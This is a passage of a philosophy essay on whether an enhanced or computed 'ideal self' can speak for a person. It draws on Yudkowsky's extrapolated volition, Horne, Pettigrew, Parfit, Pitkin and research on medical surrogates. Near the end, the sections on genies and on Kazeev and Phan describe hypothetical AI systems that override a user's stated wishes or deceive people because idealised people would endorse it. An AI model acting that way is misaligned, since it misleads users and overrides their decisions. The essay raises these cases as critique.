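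At 130 both women have the same abilities, but one puts independence first and the other puts family first. This is called path dependence, because the final values depend on the order of the improvements as well as the improvements themselves. It can happen even if each treatment always does the same thing. Suppose one treatment halves Ana's score for honesty and another adds 20 points. Starting from 100, she ends at 70 if the halving comes first and at 60 if it comes second.

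Learning can have the same effect. Ana might read a novel about a family that breaks up over a published diary, and a history of her city that relies on old diaries. Whichever she reads first may affect what she notices in the other. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, though many may lead to the same opinions.

A perfect reasoner with given starting beliefs will reach the same final beliefs from the same evidence, whatever order it arrives in. Fred will want box B no matter when he learns about the diamond. But this result concerns beliefs, and it assumes a kind of reasoning that people only approximate. Railton's hope of extrapolating to a fully informed self depended on the order of the changes making no difference, and there is little reason to expect that for values.

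If Ana really has the treatments, she takes only one route. If she comes to put independence first, she never meets the version of herself who puts family first, and she may sincerely believe that anyone with her intelligence would agree with her. A computer that extrapolates Ana could try thousands of routes and compare the results. It would probably find that the extrapolated Anas agree about some things, such as not wanting to be in pain, but people rarely need advice about such things. Arbital makes a similar prediction about humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone's extrapolated self might object to being turned into paperclips, but they might not agree on the best pizza toppings.

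### Spread and muddle

Yudkowsky's proposal allows for disagreement among a person's enhanced selves. He says a person's extrapolated volition has "spread" when it is unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. If you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has some spread. Fred the hunter-gatherer would have a lot of spread about how to write a friendly AI. Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred's history branched, as it does on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the Freds on different branches would probably write different AIs.

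"Muddle" is his word for self-contradiction. For example, if you got a banana tomorrow you wouldn't want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain that you had wanted it. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses a more serious case of the same kind. You are considering marriage, and you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry and prefer to be married if you stay single. This case needn't involve any spread, because you may be able to predict both reactions perfectly.

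More intelligence alone could produce muddle. In an example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise so much that she will think the novel poor and wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it. A treatment that improved Ana's taste could put her in the same position with everything she made.

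Extrapolating someone's wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread. It can increase spread if they are undecided about what kind of person to become, because thousands of later choices may depend on that one. It can reduce spread if being better would make their choice predictable. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

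Yudkowsky proposes that the system should leave people's options open and wait where the future depends on decisions they haven't yet made. Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken its reasons to act, but he thinks they should weaken recommendations to act much faster than warnings against acting. Even if our distant future selves have an 80 per cent chance of becoming devoted to cheesecake, he thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the confusion grows too great, he proposes that a young AI, rather than guess, should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

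Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building the rules on influence into the starting procedure, because a requirement to compromise might make it too hard to replace the procedure with a better one. The advice to be cautious still suits Ana's diaries: if 60 per cent of the extrapolated Anas would publish them and 40 per cent would burn them, the computer can recommend leaving them in the drawer, which rules out neither. But doing nothing doesn't always keep options open. If Ana is forty and can't decide whether to have a child, by the time she has waited ten years for her selves to agree, she will probably be too old to have one.

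### Greenie's possible lives

*Too many cooks* (Horne 2022, *Synthese*) argues that disagreement of this kind is a general problem for subjectivists who rely on informed desires. Informing someone's desires can add to the options they have reason to pursue, though people often assume it will narrow them down. It does narrow them when the thirsty man learns that his glass contains poison. But if you have never heard of kiwi fruit and would love it, then on most of these theories you have some reason to try it. The same goes for every life you would love if you knew about it.

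Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology investment banker. She might also thrive as a violent eco-terrorist, with stimulating plans to make, loyal comrades and an overwhelming sense of purpose. Someone who believes in independent values can rule out the eco-terrorist's life because it is wrong to kill people, but a subjectivist can rule it out only if Greenie's own desires give grounds for doing so.

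A single ideal Greenie might understand all these lives and find several of them equally good, in which case her advice doesn't tell the actual Greenie which to choose. Or perhaps no single mind could appreciate both marine biology and terrorism from the inside. Greenie would then have several ideal selves, some of them horrified by others, and she still wouldn't know what to do.

We might break the tie by choosing the best-organised ideal self, or the one whose values fit together most elegantly. Horne objects that if elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, all the candidates already have it, so it can't decide between them. If it isn't, the subjectivist is relying on an independent value.

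### Is any ideal self more you?

A more appealing suggestion is that Greenie should listen to the ideal self most like her actual self. Scientists sometimes choose between two equally good theories by picking the one that requires them to give up fewer beliefs. Greenie could likewise pick the ideal self who keeps the most of what she cares about now.

Horne rejects this, partly because it isn't clear how to measure closeness. We could count the desires that survive, or consider how strong they are or how long the person has had them. Several ideal selves might also be equally close. More fundamentally, we improve people's desires because people are often mistaken, so we should expect many ideal selves to be very different from the originals. Horne also thinks it's wrong to suppose that some of your ideal selves are more you than others. Each is you with full information and faultless reasoning,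 so each has an equal claim on you.

This last point is right if "more you" means closer to being numerically identical to you, because identity is all-or-nothing. But psychological connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit (1973) argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that its strength can matter morally, so that a promise may bind someone less if they have little connection with the person who made it. If one ideal Greenie keeps 700 of the real Greenie's 1,000 psychological features and another keeps 200, the first is more closely connected to her, and it would be natural to say that the first is more like the real Greenie.

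By definition, neither ideal self has any mistakes left to correct. If the second has lost 500 more features than the first, not all of those losses were necessary to correct Greenie's errors. Horne therefore could not explain all the extra losses by replying that more of the second self's features depended on mistakes. Greenie could reasonably prefer an adviser who has changed no more than necessary.

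Horne would then ask why Greenie's starting point should matter, since it is only a set of facts about her psychology. But a subjectivist already gives it great importance. If it didn't matter, there would be no reason to consult an improved Greenie rather than an improved version of her neighbour. So closeness to that starting point seems a fair way to choose between some ideal selves. It won't always work, because closeness is still hard to measure. The conservationist might keep more of Greenie's desires while the banker keeps the stronger ones.

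### A vote among nine selves

Horne next considers letting the ideal selves vote, and calls this the democratic solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Greenie has nine ideal selves voting on three careers.

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conservationist | Biologist | Banker |
| 3 | Banker | Biologist | Conservationist |
| 2 | Biologist | Banker | Conservationist |

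Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, the conservationist wins with four votes. In a run-off between the top two, the biologist drops out and her two supporters switch to the banker, who wins by five votes to four. A Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second choice. The biologist then wins with 11 points, while the conservationist and the banker get 8 each.

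Greenie's ideal selves kept the same preferences in all these elections, but each career won under one of the voting rules. She therefore can't follow their vote until she has chosen a rule, and she needs a reason for that choice.

There is a good case for the biologist. She would beat the conservationist by five votes to four and the banker by six to three in head-to-head votes, and none of the nine selves ranks her last. The conservationist wins under plurality voting but would lose to either rival head-to-head. But a Borda count treats a voter's first and second choices as being as far apart as their second and third. If the four conservationists think biology is almost as bad as banking, the four points they give the biologist exaggerate how much they would like that life.

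Letting the selves choose the rule wouldn't help. If they care only about the result, they will rank the rules by the career each one produces. The four conservationists, for example, will prefer plurality, then the Borda count, then the run-off. The vote on the rules will therefore repeat the vote on careers, and somebody will still have to decide how to count it.

The result also depends on who gets a vote. Suppose the computer happened to explore twice as many routes leading to selves like the three bankers, so that there were six of them. The banker would then win under plurality and tie with the biologist at 14 points under the Borda count. Greenie's advice would change because of how the computer searched, even though Greenie herself would be the same.

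### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) compare Yudkowsky's proposal with theories of ideal advisers and describe an elected parliament that represents one person. A computer simulates many versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become members of the parliament, where they can trade with one another as well as vote on what the person should do.

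The idea of a parliament, adapted from Bostrom, is partly a reply to another of Sobel's objections. People's outlooks change during their lives, so Ana has one fully informed self based on her outlook at thirty, another based on her outlook at forty, and so on. These selves may disagree, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary, but the parliament can hear them all. It also means that no single adviser has to live every life and remember them all, because each member has to know only its own.

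Trading lets the members take account of how much they care. Greenie's four conservationists might fear that the banker would win a run-off. They could offer to support the biologist's life if it includes spending half the year protecting a coral reef, and the two biologists might agree. Together they would have six of the nine votes. Greenie would get a life that wasn't on the original ballot and that most of her ideal selves find acceptable.

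Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament has weaknesses. No member has the experience to compare its own life with all the others. The organisers must choose the members carefully, because if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. The members might still think an ordinary life is not worth living. Detailed simulations of people might themselves be people, to whom the organisers would have duties. The members could also have interests of their own, and might vote for whichever life would make the original more like them.

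These problems matter less if the parliament is only used to estimate what is good for the person. Muehlhauser and Williamson present it as a way for a machine to find this out with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, and they don't claim that the parliament's decision makes anything good for the person. A doctor who consults three colleagues may learn something useful even if there is no perfect way to combine their opinions.

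In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model anyone had offered for handling spread. He added that it could never have too many voices, though a computer can model only so many. More voices may well make the parliament's decisions more reliable if the first few were an unlucky sample. But adding voices doesn't settle which routes to sample from, or how many seats each kind of self should have.

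### Letting the original choose

Horne expects that someone could find a voting procedure that always gave an answer, but objects to the democratic solution on other grounds. Ordinary people could hardly ever work out the result of an election among their ideal selves. Even if someone told Greenie that biology had won, she might not care. Some of her selves might have supported it for the sake of the whales and others for the salary, and some of their reasons might contradict each other. Her indifference would be a problem for subjectivism, which was supposed to keep a person's reasons close to what moves them.

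Horne prefers a trusteeship solution, in which the actual Greenie should follow the recommendations of the ideal self she would choose to be if she could survey them all. The chosen self acts like a trustee, or like an elected representative who uses her own judgment about what is best, so she needn't follow Greenie's present preferences on every question.

Horne argues that the actual Greenie can choose between her ideal selves, even though we consulted them because she was ignorant and confused. Her ignorance doesn't matter at this stage, on Horne's view, because all the remaining candidates are fully informed and consistent, so she can't choose one that has made a mistake. Similarly, a doctor might rule out the drugs that would harm a patient and then let the patient decide between the rest.

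Horne also denies that people would always choose the most familiar self. Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this is what she has been looking for all along. That answers the charge of timidity, but it also means the solution rules out little. If she would choose that self, she has reason to blow up power stations, and a subjectivist has no further ground for telling her not to.

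Suppose Greenie chooses the conservationist but a week later starts living as the banker would advise. Horne argues that she may be making a mistake, even though both were ideal selves, because her ideal selves change as she does. A banker based on Greenie today must take into account the commitment she made last week and what she would lose by abandoning it. If that banker still recommends banking, she can switch, but she can't rely on advice meant for her before she had committed to anything.

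Horne thinks thoughtful people already do something like this. Somebody may turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it. But they are usually comparing a few lives they understand fairly well. Greenie would have to survey thousands of selves, some of whom she could understand only after years of study, and the order in which she met them might affect her choice. Horne accepts that the solution works only if there is a definite fact about whom she would choose. Path dependence makes this doubtful, because if she would choose whichever of the biologist and the banker she met first, the solution doesn't decide between them.

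Still, this differs from simply obeying the most intelligent self available. If many other improved versions of Ana were possible, Ana at 130 can't claim authority over her younger self just by being one of them. On Horne's view, she would have that authority only if the younger Ana would have chosen her from among them.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* deals with a more ordinary problem. He had spent years trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that becoming a parent might change his values. He suggests that someone in this position should decide as if for a group made up of their past, present and future selves.

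His theory combines the values of these selves but uses only the person's present beliefs. At every age a person tries to believe what is true, so if Ana reasons well, her present beliefs already take account of what she learned earlier. Her values at different ages have no such common aim, so a future self could complain if her present self ignored what she would come to care about.

The value of an option a is

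V(a) = Σₛ Pᵃ(s) Σᵢ αₛᵢ Uᵃₛᵢ.

Here s is one way the person's life could go, including how their values would develop, and Pᵃ(s) is how likely the person thinks that life is if they choose option a. Uᵃₛᵢ is how highly the self at time i in that life values what happens in it. The weight αₛᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much that self's opinion counts, and the weights within each life add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest total.

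For example, Aneri has offers to train as a police officer or as a conservation officer. At present she would value life in the police at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and will value her life there at 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change and she will still value it at 5. She ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α, which leaves 1 − α for her future self. Conservation then scores 5 whatever the weight, and the police scores

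3α + 10(1 − α).

This is more than 5 if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71. With a weight of 0.6 on her present self, joining the police scores 5.8, so she should join. With a weight of 0.8, it scores 4.4, so she shouldn't.

The calculation works only if Aneri measures both selves' values on the same scale. Otherwise, it is like averaging two temperatures when one is in Celsius and the other in Fahrenheit. If her future self's enthusiasm for the police should count as 20 instead of 10, she should join unless she gives her present self a weight of more than about 0.88. Pettigrew thinks such comparisons are possible, though he spends a whole chapter defending them.

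The scale is a particular problem for enhancement. Suppose a treatment would make Ana delight in sweeping floors so much that she valued it at 1,000. Even if she now values it at zero and gives that future self a weight of only one per cent, sweeping floors scores 10. She could give that self an even smaller weight, because Pettigrew lets the weights differ from one possible life to another. But then the score depends mostly on the weight, and she needs some way to set it.

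Pettigrew considers almost no way of weighting a person's different selves irrational. He suggests considerations that people might want to take into account, and the most important is psychological connectedness. A person may reasonably give more weight to the selves with whom they are more closely connected. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Burri objects that this gives people little practical help. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that after he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Under the theory alone, he may sign or refuse, depending on the weights he gives his present and future selves. Connectedness favours his present self and so favours signing.

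Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. If she goes by connectedness, she should commit the money to the portraits, although her later values seem morally better. She could give better values more weight, which is consistent with the theory. But someone who is unsure how to choose between her selves may be just as unsure how to weigh them.

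Judging by connectedness also leads to different answers at different times. Suppose that only six of Ana's original thousand links survive the hundred treatments. Ana at thirty and Ana at 130 would each give the other almost no weight, so at 130 she could publish the diaries with little regard for what her younger self wanted.

Pettigrew also argues that if a present self has justly benefited from certain sacrifices its past selves made, it owes their wishes some weight. This might protect the younger Ana. One of his examples is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician, then suddenly stopped caring about music and decided to study physics. Her earlier selves had given up time with friends to practise and to do well at school, and without their schoolwork she wouldn't have her university place. Pettigrew thinks it reasonable for her to consider what her earlier selves wanted when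 a friend asks her to join a band.

Suppose Ana paid for her treatments with the money she had saved at thirty for the house by the lake. The woman of 130 owes her intelligence to that sacrifice. By Pettigrew's principle, she should give some weight to the instruction about the diaries, even if she no longer sees any point in privacy and shares almost nothing with the woman who wrote it. Pettigrew regards this as closer to a moral requirement than a rational one, and the requirement doesn't depend on which woman has the better judgment.

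## Standing to speak for the original

On Pettigrew's view, Ana at 130 may be obliged to give some weight to what she wanted at thirty. Suppose she accepts this, and a publisher who hopes to print the diaries asks her whether her younger self would have agreed. According to premise 4 of the argument from gradual change, a self that keeps the original's values may speak for the original. To consider the premise in its most favorable case, we can assume that the treatments have left all of Ana's values unchanged.

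Even if the enhanced person shared Ana's values, that wouldn't by itself entitle them to speak for her. Being like-minded doesn't entitle a friend to open her post, and a stranger with exactly the same values couldn't sell her house or sign a contract with her publisher.

A representative doesn't need to share the values of the person they represent either. At thirty, Ana hires a lawyer to stop a newspaper from printing a stolen page of the diaries. He thinks secrecy is unhealthy and would happily publish his own diaries. But he speaks for her in court because she hired him, and he must stop if she dismisses him.

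A defender of premise 4 might reply that Ana at 130 is no stranger, because she is the woman who wrote the diaries. That may well entitle her to decide what happens to them, but it would do so even if she had lost all her old values, just as a religious convert still owns the house he bought before converting. If her values haven't changed, she is also a good witness to what she would have wanted at thirty. Even together, though, owning the diaries and being a good witness don't give her permission to speak for a woman who left written instructions to the contrary.

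### Appointing a representative

The political theorist Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, separated several things people mean when they say that one person represents another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, they may mean that the representative resembles the people represented, acts in their interests, or holds the position in the right way. This last meaning involves authorization, the process by which someone becomes a representative, and accountability, which includes the power of the represented to punish or remove the representative. A lazy member of parliament still represents the town that elected her, but a newspaper columnist who agrees with everyone in the town does not.

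Premise 4 bases authorization on resemblance. Ana could have given authorization herself by signing a statement at thirty that the woman she became could decide what she would have wanted. Signing might have been unwise, since people seem to underestimate how much they will change, but it would have counted. Her consent to the treatments doesn't count in the same way, because agreeing to a procedure, such as having a tooth out, doesn't appoint the person you are afterward to speak for the person you were before.

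Accountability is harder to arrange. Voters can remove a representative at the next election, but a woman of thirty can't dismiss the person she will be at 130. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offers a partial solution. She distinguishes between monitoring and punishing representatives and choosing people at the start who already want what the voters want. If the voters choose well, they can spend less effort on monitoring, and the representative is accountable mainly by explaining what she has done. The best use a defender of premise 4 could make of shared values is as a reason to trust a representative who can't be removed.

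Even on Mansbridge's model, somebody has to choose the representative, and the explanation has to reach the people represented. She distinguishes one-way explanations, like the published opinions of the US Supreme Court, from conversations in which both sides ask questions and find out whether they still agree. Ana at 130 could write a careful preface to the diaries explaining why she had ignored the instructions she was given. Her brother could read it and complain, but the woman who gave the instructions could not.

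The publisher may still find it natural to take the older Ana's word. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that audiences often treat someone as speaking for a group that never chose them, for example by quoting their opinions as the group's or inviting them to meetings in its place. This gives the person influence, but Salkin denies that it is authorization. Some of these people don't know that anyone treats them as representatives. Ana at 130 could gain influence over her younger self's reputation in the same way, because she is the person everyone thinks to ask.

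Pitkin also thinks that a representative must act in the interests of people who are themselves capable of judgment, and in such a way that they don't object to what the representative does in their name. The representative needn't wait for their instructions, but their wishes must still count. Ana at thirty foresaw the question and objected in writing. If her older self publishes the diaries anyway, she may be within her rights as their owner, but she can't easily claim to be acting in the younger woman's name.

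### Delegates and trustees

Elected representatives also face instructions they think mistaken. Some people see a representative as a delegate, who should do what the voters ask, and others as a trustee, who should do what she judges best. In a 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, Edmund Burke promised to give their wishes great weight and put their interests above his own, but said he owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

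As a delegate, Ana at 130 would follow the younger Ana's instruction not to publish the diaries. As a trustee, she could publish them anyway if she judged that best for the younger Ana. Burke's view seems to suit an enhanced self well, because her main contribution is better judgment.

But Burke was speaking to people who could vote for somebody else. Pitkin also explains that for Burke, interest has "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". On this view, an interest exists whether or not anybody wants what it requires, so a wise representative can discover it by thinking. If Ana's interests are like that, the best trustee is whoever thinks best, and a clever stranger would do as well as a clever Ana. If her interests depend on what she cares about, a trustee who ignores her explicit wishes needs to explain how she knows better. Ana at 130 can give such an explanation in some cases,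 for instance if the secrecy was meant only to protect her mother, who has since died.

Burke also told the voters that once they had chosen a member for Bristol, he belonged to Parliament and served the whole nation. Ana at 130 might likewise consider the good of her whole life, not only her first thirty years. This could be a sensible way to decide, but the younger Ana would then be one of many selves whose interests count, and the Ana weighing those interests would be another.

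According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrew Rehfeld suggests that the old debate treats three separate matters as one: whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment she relies on, and how far she responds to sanctions. Ana at 130 could aim only at the younger Ana's good and still rely entirely on her own judgment, and the younger Ana could not sanction her. Horne's trusteeship solution avoided part of this problem by letting the original choose her trustee, but Ana did not get to choose the successor her treatments produced.

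### The Russian nobleman

The original can sometimes take precautions against the person she expects to become. Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later changes his mind and begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man who asks her to revoke the document as only "his corrupted later self".

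She promises. By middle age, her husband has lost his ideals. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

Ordinarily, that would settle the matter, because a person to whom you have made a promise can release you from it. The release may not count if something clouds their judgment. If a friend makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you needn't give him one when he begs, because he is begging out of addiction. But the Russian is in his right mind. Nor does the promise seem to remain binding because the young man anticipated the request. Parfit compares him to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

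Parfit nevertheless thinks that the wife may reasonably believe she is still bound. She loved and married the young man, and she made her promise to him. If she thinks of her middle-aged husband as a later self who has replaced the young man, the only person who could have released her is gone. Her promise is like one made to a man, since dead, that she would look after his children.

Suppose Ana at thirty made her brother promise to keep the key to the drawer, and Ana at 130 asks him for it. Her judgment has never been clearer, so he can't refuse on the grounds that it is clouded. He can refuse only if he thinks the woman he made the promise to is in some important sense no longer there.

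Parfit's view offers Ana's brother some guidance. Parfit thinks that how much a future person should matter to you depends on how closely you are connected to that person and on whether you value the features that person will have. If hypnosis removed Parfit's untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life, he would be less connected to the man who woke up but might be delighted with him. The young Russian, by contrast, expects to lose what he values most. Ana did not say that she valued privacy that highly when she asked her brother to keep the key. If she would have welcomed most of her later changes, he has less reason to treat the later Ana as the younger Ana's replacement.

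The case creates a difficulty for an enhanced self who wants to cancel arrangements like these. If Ana at 130 is the same self who asked for the promise, she can release her brother, but then she is changing her mind and doesn't need to claim that the younger Ana would have agreed. If she is a different self, she can't release him, and she needs some authorization from the younger Ana to speak for her at all. In both cases, her unchanged values don't play the role that premise 4 gives them.

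She also can't switch between the descriptions as it suits her. Parfit considers a bank robber who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. People can see he is insincere. An enhanced Ana would invite the same suspicion if she called the diaries hers when she signed the contract but the instructions somebody else's when her brother mentioned them.

Promises that the original made to other people raise a further problem. If Ana at thirty promised to pay for her brother's care in old age, the woman of 130 might say that she is too loosely connected to the person who promised. Parfit's view that a promise can bind less as the connections weaken gives her some support. He thinks that punishment works the same way, so a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize may no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. But Ana's brother may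 have saved less because of the promise, and if enhancement cancelled debts, people could get enhanced to escape theirs.

The nobleman's wife also has to consider that the middle-aged man will have to live without the land. Parfit argues elsewhere that someone who sees the parts of a life as somewhat like separate people may think it unfair to burden a child merely to benefit the adult the child will become. The same reasoning can apply in the other direction. If the middle-aged Russian is different enough from his younger self that he can't cancel the promise, he is also different enough to complain that another man gave away his inheritance. His wife can consistently feel both bound by her promise and sorry for him.

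### When the earlier self is more capable

The nobleman's two selves were equally able to judge, but in medicine the earlier self is often much more capable than the later one. An advance directive is a document in which a competent person states what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease who values her creativity and independence. She signs a directive refusing life-sustaining treatment if she develops severe dementia. When she does develop it, she is contented. She then catches pneumonia and, when asked, says she wants to live.

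The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the authority of the earlier, competent self in such cases. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, has argued against treating the earlier preferences as decisive. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska also sides with the patient as she is now, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things and that this is a kind of autonomy others should respect.

If the patient is the same person throughout, we would normally follow her present wishes. A man who swore at twenty never to refuse a steak doesn't have to eat one if he is now a vegetarian. If she has become a different person, it is hard to see why somebody else's directive should decide whether she lives. We could treat the woman who signed it as a close relative, but the patient may be psychologically more like the other people on her ward than like that woman.

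An argument that the encyclopedia associates with Jeff McMahan also supports the directive. The years before the dementia make up by far the larger part of the woman's life, and strong psychological links connect them. What is good for that part may come closest to what is good for her life as a whole, so perhaps it should prevail. Ana's life may have no such dominant part. If the treatments break her original links quickly, only stages fairly close together are strongly connected. If they break them slowly enough, the whole century is connected, and the argument gives no special authority to its earliest or latest stages.

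The dementia case is so hard because the earlier self has the better judgment, but the later self will live or die by the decision. With real enhancement, the later self has the better judgment and also bears the consequences. If Ana at thirty had signed a paper forbidding doctors to treat her pneumonia at 130, the older Ana could tear it up. Neither side of the dispute about dementia would have reason to object, because she understands the choice better than her younger self did and it is her life at risk.

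But this entitles her to decide for herself at 130, and it doesn't make her decision the younger woman's. Jaworska's point also suggests that a less intelligent self doesn't lose its claims merely because a more intelligent one is available. If a woman with dementia can value things in a way that others should respect, so can Ana at thirty, who is unintelligent only compared with someone who has had a hundred treatments.

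### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't decide and has left no directive, doctors often ask a relative to decide as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. Researchers have tested how well relatives do this by describing an imaginary illness, asking patients which treatments they would want, and separately asking their relatives to predict the answers. In 2006 Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive.

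A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median agreement rate of 71 per cent for imagined conditions that affect the mind, with the middle half of the results between 64 and 75 per cent. In one of the studies, which Sulmasy led in 1994, relatives in 50 pairs were right 67 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 57 to 81 per cent depending on the scenario.

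These figures can overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes, because some choices are easy to predict without knowing the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered four situations after a stroke. In one, the question was whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment.

| | Patient wanted the drug | Patient did not want the drug |
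|---|---|---|
| Relative predicted yes | 191 | 4 |
| Relative predicted no | 4 | 1 |

The relatives were right in 192 of 200 cases, or 96 per cent, but a stranger who always predicted "yes" would have been right in 195. The relatives identified one of the five patients who didn't want the drug.

The researchers allowed for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Since 97.5 per cent of patients and 97.5 per cent of relatives chose the drug, they would have agreed about 95.1 per cent of the time even if the relatives had known nothing specific about their own patient. Actual agreement was only 0.9 points higher, out of a possible 4.9, which gives a kappa of about 0.18. This was the best result of the four. Kappa was slightly below zero on whether the patient would join one kind of clinical trial.

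An enhanced Ana would probably predict her younger self's answers better than this, because she has memories that no relative has, if she has kept them. But she could also look more reliable than she is. If she says that the younger Ana wouldn't have wanted to be in pain, she will be right, as anyone would be. People differ on questions like the diaries, so the useful evidence there is whether she can identify how the younger Ana was unusual.

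*I Wish I Knew* reports that people whom patients have formally appointed to decide for them don't seem to predict patients' wishes better than other relatives do. Earlier conversations about the end of life may not help much either, though they make relatives less likely to say they don't know. Sulmasy's study found higher accuracy among pairs who had talked, so the evidence on conversations is mixed. If the appointed relatives are no more accurate, their authority must come from the appointment rather than from accuracy.

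Some patients may care more about who decides for them than about how accurately that person predicts their wishes. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports that most older Korean and Japanese adults in the studies it covers preferred to leave medical decisions to their families. It also notes that the people who decide for patients often don't know what treatment the patients would want. A patient who says "let my daughter decide" may still prefer her to a stranger with a better record of predicting patients' wishes.

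Researchers have proposed computer programs, called patient preference predictors, to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use a predictor because they had decided according to what was best for the patient, not what the patient would have chosen. Many of the 26 thought the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. They also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the programs might be biased against minority groups.

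Twenty-six interviews can't show what most families think, but these people sensibly distinguished between consulting a prediction, which they would do, and letting it replace them, which they would not. Patients in earlier research strongly supported predictors, which suggests that a patient could authorize a program in advance, just as she could appoint her daughter. Her authorization would give the program a standing that accuracy alone could not.

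According to Premise 5, what holds of a self one really becomes also holds of a self someone only computes. Applying this premise requires a computer to do more than a preference predictor does, which is to estimate what a patient would choose with the mind she had. Researchers can test a preference predictor on patients who are still able to answer, though they can't find out what people want once they have lost the ability to decide. There is no comparable test for a program that describes Ana after a hundred imaginary treatments unless somebody has had the treatments. Even if the program predicted the present Ana well, we would have little idea whether it was right about the extrapolated one.

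### Friends, genies and the word no

Yudkowsky says that in everyday life, people should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and no politician should claim to be carrying out Fred's true will while Fred is protesting. Yudkowsky thinks people aren't good enough at extrapolating and are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. He mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognises.

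Under this rule, the computed Ana's view may be heard, but it can't override Ana's own. A friend who has seen the computer's report can tell Ana that she would probably publish the diaries if she thought about her brother differently. If Ana thinks about it and still says no, the friend can't send them to the publisher on behalf of a wiser Ana.

Yudkowsky doesn't apply the same rule to a very powerful servant. Suppose Fred's genie tries to explain that one of his wishes is dangerous. Fred tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this helping Fred, and he sees little moral difference between murdering someone with a genie bottle and murdering them with a bullet.

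Fred's protest seems to settle the matter with his friend but not with the genie. We can reconcile the two cases by distinguishing between refusing Fred and speaking for him. A pharmacist who won't sell Fred a dangerous dose refuses on her own account. She needs no authority from him, and she doesn't claim that he secretly wants her to refuse. The genie can refuse in the same way, but it would need much more justification to grant a wish Fred had never made on the ground that a better Fred would have made it.

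This may also help to explain why Yudkowsky would let very distant selves forbid things more easily than command them. His example of future selves devoted to cheesecake concerned how much confidence to place in an extrapolation, but he also ties the confidence required to how much of the future is at stake. Ruling out a narrow range of possible futures takes little influence, so he would accept a warning from more distant selves and with less agreement among people. He would require more agreement to steer everyone into a narrow range, because that takes far more influence.

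The width of the range matters because a long enough list of prohibitions amounts to a command. If Ana has ten job offers and the computer forbids nine of them, it has chosen her job. Even one prohibition can be severe if it concerns the man she wants to marry. Stopping Ana from doing something also goes further than refusing to help her do it. The pharmacist can keep her pills behind the counter, but she can't lock Fred in his house to keep him from going to another shop. Yudkowsky's distant selves would therefore need better grounds for stopping people from acting than for having the system withhold its help.

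Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would not let an extrapolated will settle every question, however confident the extrapolation. They argue that an AI system should solve its users' problems competently, but only within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. In their example, a system following Yudkowsky's proposal deceives people because it concludes that idealised people would endorse some well-meant deception. Their own proposal rules this out, because they refuse to let "even extrapolated wanting override the constraints".

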